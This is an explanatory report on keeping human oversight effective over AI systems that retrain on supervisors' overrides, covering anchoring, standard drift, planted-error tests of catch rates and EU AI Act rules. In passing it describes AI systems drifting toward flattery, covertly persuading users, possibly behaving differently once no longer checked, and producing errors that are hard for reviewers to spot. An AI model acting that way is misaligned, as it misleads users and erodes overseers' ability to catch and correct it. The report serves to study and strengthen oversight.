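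Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared how people labelled text with and without suggestions from the language model GPT-4. Groups of five people marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in each of 200 quotations from community discussions in New York. Without suggestions, a majority of the group chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other groups saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions didn't save any time.

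The influenced labels also made GPT-4 look much better than it was. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the same model scored 0.47 against labels people chose unaided and 0.79 against labels they chose after seeing its suggestions. In an override log, this effect would make an unchanged system look as if it had learned its job. Some of the extra agreement may have been deserved, since the task is subjective and a suggestion can draw attention to a theme that people overlooked.

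Specialists lean towards suggestions too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. A common measure of the AI's influence is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

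If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. The advice improved accuracy overall, although in about 7% of cases wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate. Giving a good adviser half the weight is often sensible, but it becomes a problem when the final estimate goes into the training data as if the expert had reached it independently.

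Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied what leads people to accept wrong suggestions. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures than the other half and missed more errors, but it also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones, so its overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%).

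Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor starting with three wrong suggestions in a row made a difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A system they supervised could therefore drift further on matters that require expertise. Since everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to anchoring.

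A suggestion can also hide a person's doubts. In one comparison in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the 1% to only 7%, though it made them more likely to override the advice. A veto system has the same weakness if it treats silence as approval and has no button for "not sure".

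*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university that gave its admissions officers a computer-generated score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. Two equally accurate models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw. Across 19,545 applications, a more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

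The difference may arise because the admissions officers saw the score next to essays and recommendation letters and had to reach their own decision, whereas a supervisor with a veto sees a finished decision and can often let it stand by doing nothing. Lee and colleagues didn't compare these arrangements, but their result is a reason to present a system's view as one piece of evidence when the person has time to decide.

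### Retraining on decisions the system influenced

Anchoring alone slows learning but doesn't necessarily cause drift. Suppose a system's estimate is 20 points higher than the person's own view, and the person gives that estimate a weight of 0.5. The recorded decision is then 10 points too high. If the system learns to copy that decision and the person's own view stays the same, its next estimate is 10 points too high, the one after that is 5 points too high, and the error keeps halving.

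The trouble starts when something else, such as misleading approval, keeps pushing the estimate up. If the push is 2 points per round, the error settles at

push / (1 − weight of advice) = 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 points.

With a weight of 0.9, the same push leaves a permanent error of 20 points. Anchoring therefore multiplies errors from other sources. The calculation assumes that the person records a decision every time, but under a full veto people often let small errors stand, so the system may never correct them.

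Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) analyse the cycle more generally in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. A company gives its staff a model, records the decisions they make with its help, and trains the next model to match those decisions. Each version is better than the last if people improve on the model's advice, and worse if they make it worse. The process stops at a *stable point*, where people's decisions are exactly as good as the model's.

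A stable point can be good or bad, and the company can't tell which from its own records. In both cases the model's outputs match its users' decisions, so the override rate would be close to zero. Sühr and colleagues therefore recommend checking some decisions against an outside source, for example by asking independent experts to confirm a diagnosis or following up with the patient.

In one experiment, 1,408 people tried to fill a knapsack with the most valuable items they could without exceeding a weight limit. People without advice achieved 90.9% of the best possible value. Those advised by a weak model, which achieved 72% on its own, reached 89.4%, and those advised by a model that achieved 92% reached 92.6%. If a company started with the weak model and kept retraining on people's solutions, quality should therefore rise to about 92% and stay there.

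This is encouraging, but Sühr and colleagues inferred the climb without doing the retraining. They trained all their models on perfect solutions, and those models may make different mistakes from models that learn from people. The task was also unusually easy to check because the screen showed the total value of each solution, whereas a doctor considering a diagnosis has no such total. Even with the total on screen, participants sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one the model had offered them.

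### When the person's standards move

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the remaining route. The email program's drafts become 0.1 units more flattering each round. The manager overrides a draft if the gap between it and her standard is more than 1 unit. However, her standard also moves towards the drafts each round, by 20% of the previous gap. If *g* is the gap, then

next *g* = *g* + 0.1 − 0.2*g* = 0.8*g* + 0.1.

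The gap stops growing when 0.2*g* equals 0.1, so it settles at 0.5, only half of what would trigger an override.

| Round | Movement of the drafts | Movement of her standard | Gap | Gap if her standard stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1.1 (override) |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.51 | 0.49 | – |
| 50 | 5.0 | 4.50 | 0.50 | – |

After 50 rounds, the drafts have moved 5 units, the user's standard has moved about 4.5, and she hasn't overridden anything. If her standard had stayed fixed, she would have overridden a draft at round 11.

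A veto is much better at stopping sudden changes than slow ones. The gap settles at the drift per round divided by the share of the gap that her standard closes each round. With a share of 20%, she will never object to a drift of 0.2 units per round or less. If the drafts move 0.3 units per round, she overrides one in round 5, one round later than she would have with a fixed standard.

The result also depends heavily on her standard closing 20% of the gap each round. If it closed only 2%, she would override the original drift of 0.1 in round 12, almost as soon as if her standard had never moved. Experiments on persuasion give some indirect evidence about how easily people's views shift.

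AI can change people's minds in an open argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not increase it.

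Covert influence during ordinary use appears to be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had 3,160 people use a specially built chatbot for twelve weeks, the first four to get used to it. For one group, the chatbot then argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations respectively.

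The effect was small partly because basic income seldom came up. Despite efforts to encourage the topic, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. Even if the chatbot influenced only the other 60%, the effect on them was only about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.6), roughly a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign of the build-up that the drift model would predict.

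In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had secret instructions to present it favourably. The conversations moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Covert influence can therefore last when the subject is sure to come up, as it is for a supervisor. Someone who checks 50 proposals each working day sees 2,000 in eight weeks, all about the same work. But proposals don't come with persuasive arguments, and people may hold their professional standards more firmly than their opinions on an unfamiliar policy. The experiment suggests that rapid shifts like the 20% in the model are unlikely for political opinions, but it provides much less evidence about working standards.

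### Drift or a considered change of mind

A standard can also change for good reasons. The manager might notice that clients reply sooner to longer emails and decide to write more of them. Training that kept returning the program to her old style would then go against what she wants.

Sharma and colleagues judge a change in someone's behaviour by whether the person's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgements and actions fit their own values. They don't count the change as harmful in itself. By this standard, a pathologist who learns from a good AI to estimate tumour cells more accurately hasn't drifted.

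A team could find out which kind of change has happened by showing the manager two undated emails, one from round 1 and one from round 50, and asking which she would rather send and why. She never faced this choice in the model, because each draft differed only slightly from the one before. If the newer email dismays her, the program has drifted. If she prefers it because of how clients have responded, she probably changed her mind for good reasons, and the team can check this against the clients' replies.

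Her preference alone is weak evidence, because the standard she is judging by may have changed. If she can only say that the newer email looks normal, the team should look for other evidence, such as whether her clients like it. When people change their minds deliberately, they should record the date and the reason, so that a later reviewer doesn't mistake the change for drift.

### Countermeasures and their costs

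Anchoring is the easiest problem to detect. The person decides a random sample of cases before seeing the system's proposal, and the team compares these decisions with the ones the person makes when the proposal is visible. The person loses the system's help on the sampled cases and has to do more work. The sample also can't be very small, because with 50 blind decisions, an observed agreement rate of 80% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, and with 200 by about 6. For a robot that acts every few seconds, the person would have to make these decisions afterwards from recordings.

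A *fixed reference set* can detect changes in a person's standards. The person decides a set of cases before starting to use the system, then decides them again every few months without seeing its proposals. Suppose an insurance worker originally approved 30 of 100 reference claims. A year later, she approves 38 of them without proposals, but 50 in a similar set with proposals. Of the 20 extra approvals, about 8 reflect a change in her own standard and 12 reflect anchoring. The team can also run each new version of the system on the same cases, which takes none of her time and would reveal the drafts' 5-unit movement in the email model. However, reference cases become outdated, and people may remember their earlier answers. Somebody also has to update the set when the person deliberately changes her standard, because the recorded decisions still reflect the old one.

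When approval is misleading, the system needs *delayed judgements*, in which people assess an action after its consequences are known. The manager could review a few sent emails each month alongside the clients' replies. Waiting slows learning, and many outcomes never appear or have several causes. A company that retrains its model every five hours, as Cursor does, can't wait a month for each reward, but it can use delayed judgements to check whether its fast signal still predicts benefit. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome, though the simulation has to be realistic enough to be worth learning from. They don't give the simulator the conversation, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

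If a system has already drifted, the team can *roll back* to an earlier version. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A rollback also removes any improvements made since the earlier version, and the team must still keep the misleading feedback out of future training.

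A rollback doesn't restore the person's standard either. If the team in the email model returned to the original drafts after round 50, the manager would find them 4.5 units too plain and start overriding them. A program that learned from those overrides would begin to drift again. Even if her standard moved back as easily as it moved away, she would override seven drafts before the gap between her standard and the drafts fell below 1. The team should pause learning after a rollback until she has reviewed the reference set and decided which standard she wants.

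## Testing the learned behaviour before relaxing the veto

Checking every proposal takes much of someone's working day, so a team whose system seems to do well will eventually want to relax the veto. Good results under supervision are weak grounds for doing so, because some of them came from the person's corrections. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separate three questions about software that advises judges: how well it predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better with its advice. Answering one doesn't settle the others. They found that judges often override the software and that there is little evidence on when overriding helps.

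### What the override rate leaves out

Suppose a person overrides 2% of proposals and never overrides a good one. Then

share of proposals that are wrong = override rate / catch rate,

and the same log fits very different policies:

| Catch rate | Wrong proposals | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 5% | 3% |

In both rows the veto stops errors in 2% of proposals, so removing it would add 2 percentage points to the error rate. The override rate therefore measures how many errors the veto prevents. It doesn't measure how many get past the person, which is about fourteen times as high in the second row as in the first (3% against 0.2%, after rounding).

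Real people also override good proposals. If they do this to a share *f* of the good ones, the formula becomes

share of proposals that are wrong = (override rate − *f*) / (catch rate − *f*).

With *f* at 1%, the estimates in the two rows fall to 1.1% and 2.6%, about half their earlier values. The classroom teacher, who rejected good proposals by habit, is an extreme case.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

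A team can estimate the catch rate by replacing a few of the system's proposals with ones the team knows are wrong and counting how many the person overrides. To prepare each case, the team can follow the order in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, by establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and then introducing a single known error. With only one change per case, the team knows exactly what the person should have noticed.

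Under a veto, the program must also block any planted error that the person misses, or the test itself will do harm. It must keep all planted errors out of the training data as well. Otherwise, when the person missed one, the system would learn from the silent approval of a mistake it never proposed.

The team should also count false alarms on good proposals, since a person who overrides everything catches every bad one. In a numerical model from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), a group of reviewers detects 21.5% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of good work. If the same reviewers may flag 20% of good work, they detect 50.6% of errors with no improvement in skill.

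*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which 12 experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If a supervisor overrode proposals at these rates and 5% of a system's proposals were wrong, the override rate would be 11.7%, and about four in five overrides would reject correct proposals. However, the experts only stated how far they agreed with the AI. They had already rated each video themselves and mostly kept their own ratings whether the AI was right or wrong, so the study can't show how many errors they would have stopped with a veto.

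The catch rate also depended on the size of the error. Experts caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If 70% of a system's real errors were off by two points, 20% by three and 10% by four, these experts would catch only 34% of them. So the team should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of error and weight the rates by how common each kind is in real work.

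It is hard to test for errors that nobody has noticed yet. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are harder for people to spot. Errors that a tester invents will tend to be easier to spot, so the estimated catch rate will tend to be too high. Real mistakes found in an earlier audit give a fairer test.

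People may also check more carefully when they know they are being tested. *Known Good, Known Bad* compares a neutral request with an explicit request to audit, and a team can do the same with its supervisors. The result under the neutral request is the better guide to how they perform in everyday work. Asking supervisors to rate themselves is no substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced hidden defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect.

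Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a person catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If that person overrides 2% of the system's decisions, the errors they miss could then make up between 0.25% and 1% of all decisions.

Where software also screens the proposals, the team should test the software and the human reviewers together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests measuring the share of planted flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the people catch. The test is worth repeating with the screening switched off, because the reviewers may have come to depend on it.

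### Four tests, in order

The tests below are ordered from the cheapest and safest to the riskiest. The team should first freeze the policy by stopping all learning, because otherwise the results would apply to a version that no longer exists.

An **audit of silent approvals** needs only an auditor's time, because the log already contains them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends tracking defects in randomly selected outputs, along with the kind of human review each output had, how severe the defect was and how long it took to find. The audit also gives a second estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If it puts the rate at about 50% but the same reviewer caught 80% of the planted errors, the planted errors were probably too easy.

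One way to test the policy is to give a frozen version the same live information as the working system and record its proposals without acting on them or showing them to anyone. Engineers often call this a *shadow run*. It can't hurt anybody, and it reveals crashes, odd proposals in rare situations and actions that somebody would have had to stop at once. But it doesn't show what would follow from the policy's mistakes, because the proposals are never carried out. If the policy would have steered a robot arm into a shelf, the real arm continues along the safe path, and the next proposal starts from there. Systems that act in sequences therefore also need trials in simulation, or real trials in which a person intervenes only to prevent damage and every intervention counts as a failure.

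**The test should use cases that the person decided unaided.** Comparing the shadow run with the day's executed actions could make the policy look better than it is, because the person may have been leaning towards an earlier version's proposals. The blind decisions used to detect anchoring avoid this problem if the team has kept them out of training. When the policy and the person disagree, either could be wrong, so disagreements need the same blind judging as audited overrides. The overall agreement rate can also mislead when one outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that always predicts "won't reoffend" is right more than 95% of the time. A system that never raises an alarm could pass in the same way, so the team should report errors separately for the cases where action was needed.

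A team should relax the veto where errors can be undone, starting with one type of action. A clinic, for example, might let its software reorder a list of reminder calls without approval while doctors still approve every drug. The team should decide beforehand what error rate would lead it to restore the veto. This stage is the first real test of whether the policy had adapted to its supervisor, since it may behave differently once she stops checking its actions. As she reviews less, the log will contain fewer overrides, so the team has to use random audits instead.

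### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose the frozen policy makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials gives approximately the same limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and below 0.01% about 30,000.

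An error rate just under 1% may still be too high. A system that makes 50 decisions a day would make about one error every two days. The result also covers only the kinds of situation in the trials, so practice with 300 calm children doesn't show how a robot will behave with an angry child.

Independence is the condition that teams break most easily. Thirty proposals to each of ten children provide less information than 300 independent trials, because a policy that suits a child once will probably suit the same child again. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between proposals to the same child, the 300 proposals provide only about as much information as 77 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to nearly 4%.

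Missed errors also weaken the result. If the judge notices 40% of errors, seeing none in 300 trials shows only that the true error rate is below about 2.5%.

Repeated retraining makes it more likely that an inadequate policy will pass the test by luck. A policy with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing. If a team produces 20 versions with that error rate and tests each one on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. A team that retrains every few hours could reach 20 versions within a week. It should therefore limit how many versions it tests, or retest a version that passes on another set of new cases before relaxing the veto.

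### How supervisors change with exposure

Even if the policy is frozen, a catch rate measured in the first week may not hold in the tenth. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, model three ways in which people change as they get used to a system's advice. With *automation bias*, they increasingly agree with the advice, whether or not it is right. With *alert fatigue*, every wrong recommendation makes them less willing to follow the next. With *calibrated reliance*, they gradually learn when to follow the advice.

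Many trials can't be used to tell these apart. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of people making decisions with software advice, and only 51 examined how the effect changed with exposure or whether it lasted afterwards. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions, fewer than many supervisors make in a morning.

One common design, which shows the advice for a random half of each person's decisions and compares the two halves, does worse than overlook the change. Each person gets only half the exposure they would have in real use, so any habits they form will be weaker. The table shows the long-run gain in correct decisions, in percentage points, calculated with Wang and Baiocchi's formulas for an invented system that is right 80% of the time. The system's advice initially makes people 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and past exposure has a lasting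 influence of strength 0.2.

| How people change | Gain measured by the trial | Gain with advice on every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 12 | 18 |
| Alert fatigue | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Calibrated reliance | 16 | 26 |

Automation bias improves decisions in this model because the advice is usually right and people agree with good and bad advice equally often. But it also reduces how often they catch errors. If people would choose the system's action 60% of the time without advice, they reject 30% of the wrong recommendations when they first see the advice and only 10% after long exposure. The average result improves while the catch rate falls by two thirds, which could lead a team to trust its supervisors too much.

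Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always get the advice, some never do, some start at staggered times and others stop at staggered times. This separates four effects:

- The *immediate effect* compares people seeing the advice for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The *habituation effect* compares long-time users with first-time users.
- The *global effect* is the sum of those two.
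- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it.

If the immediate effect is positive but the habituation effect is negative, people are either relying too much on the advice or starting to ignore it. Interviews can help establish which.

The design needs many decision-makers. In one set of simulations with automation bias, it estimated the average global effect more accurately than the half-and-half trial only with more than about 175 decision-makers when past exposure had a strong influence, and more than about 3,700 when the influence was weak. It also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, but a system that learns from overrides changes. Wang and Baiocchi leave for future work the case where the system and the decision-makers both adapt. A small team can still freeze the policy, plant errors in the first, fourth and twelfth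 weeks, and see whether the share of errors caught changes.

The skilling effect matters because a team that has relaxed the veto may need to bring it back. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which the share of unassisted procedures where doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before AI assistance was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. Changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain part of the fall. In Gan and Gan's own model, an organisation with the best automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails, because the organisation had stopped paying for practice. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75%.

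Retraining people after a failure takes time. If they lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to help, they must start with about 1.37 times the skill they need (1/0.9³). Some regulators therefore require regular practice. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft in the previous 90 days, and reactor operators who work too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 supervised hours before they return. A supervisor whose system now acts alone could stay in practice by deciding a fixed number of cases unaided every month.

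### When a more accurate version gives worse results

A supervisor also learns where a particular version tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a program's predictions for elderly patients. The developer replaces the program with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients.

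The same problem appears in an invented log of 1,000 proposals. The old version is right 800 times, and the supervisor has learned to check only the 200 cases where it fails. The new version is right 850 times, because it fixes 150 of the old errors but makes 100 new ones in cases that she no longer checks.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are right | 80% | 85% |
| Override rate | 20% | 5% |
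| Errors that take effect | 0% | 10% |

Accuracy and the override rate both suggest that the update was a success.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers in a game. An assistant labelled objects as defective or not, and the player could accept each label or work out the answer. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and working it out earned nothing, so players profited only by learning when the assistant failed. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better after the update if it added no new kinds of error. If it added new kinds, they earned less than players whose assistant stayed at 80%, until they learned the new pattern. The game was artificial, and nobody could become an expert in its objects, but this let the researchers isolate the effect of knowing the assistant's weaknesses.

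To measure the problem, they define a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

In the invented log, this is 700/800, or 87.5%. Ordinary retraining can produce a much lower score. When Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model of hospital deaths on 5,000 examples instead of 200, it became better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but its compatibility was only 40%.

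Their remedy is to add a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on the examples that the old version got right.

A larger *λ* penalises new errors more heavily. In their tests, a moderate gain in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, while a high compatibility score reduced it more. For a system that learns from overrides, "got right" should refer to verified answers. If it means proposals the person approved, the penalty will also preserve mistakes she missed.

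More recent evidence also suggests accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The comparison used different systems, not successive versions of one, so it doesn't test the effect of surprise. But a team that switched from the second system to the first and kept reviewing the same share of work could miss its reliability target.

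The team should treat each update as a partly new system. They can run every version on the fixed reference set, calculate compatibility separately for each kind of case, and tell the supervisor where the new errors are. Where compatibility is low, the team should restore the full veto until she has had time to learn the new pattern of errors. She may never have that time if updates are frequent, which is a reason to release them less often than training produces them.

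### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for *high-risk* systems, meaning AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A phone keyboard would not normally count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. This is not a general requirement for a full veto, because a person can have the power to override without approving each action. The strictest rule is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd,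 where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers systems that keep learning after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (*feedback loops*), and must take suitable measures against any that remain. Retraining on approvals that the system's own proposals have influenced looks like a clear case. Blind decisions and fixed reference sets would be reasonable countermeasures, though the article doesn't prescribe a method. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life. An accuracy figure from supervised use would be misleading if it included the supervisor's corrections.

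Neither article applies yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

For machinery, which includes many robots, the European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear when many small updates to a constantly retrained system add up to a significant change.

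Gan and Gan point out that the Act requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how an organisation should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work. The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could supply a reliable stop button, train the supervisors and warn them about automation bias, and the supervisors might still miss 60% of the errors. A buyer should therefore also ask for the results of a planted-error test.
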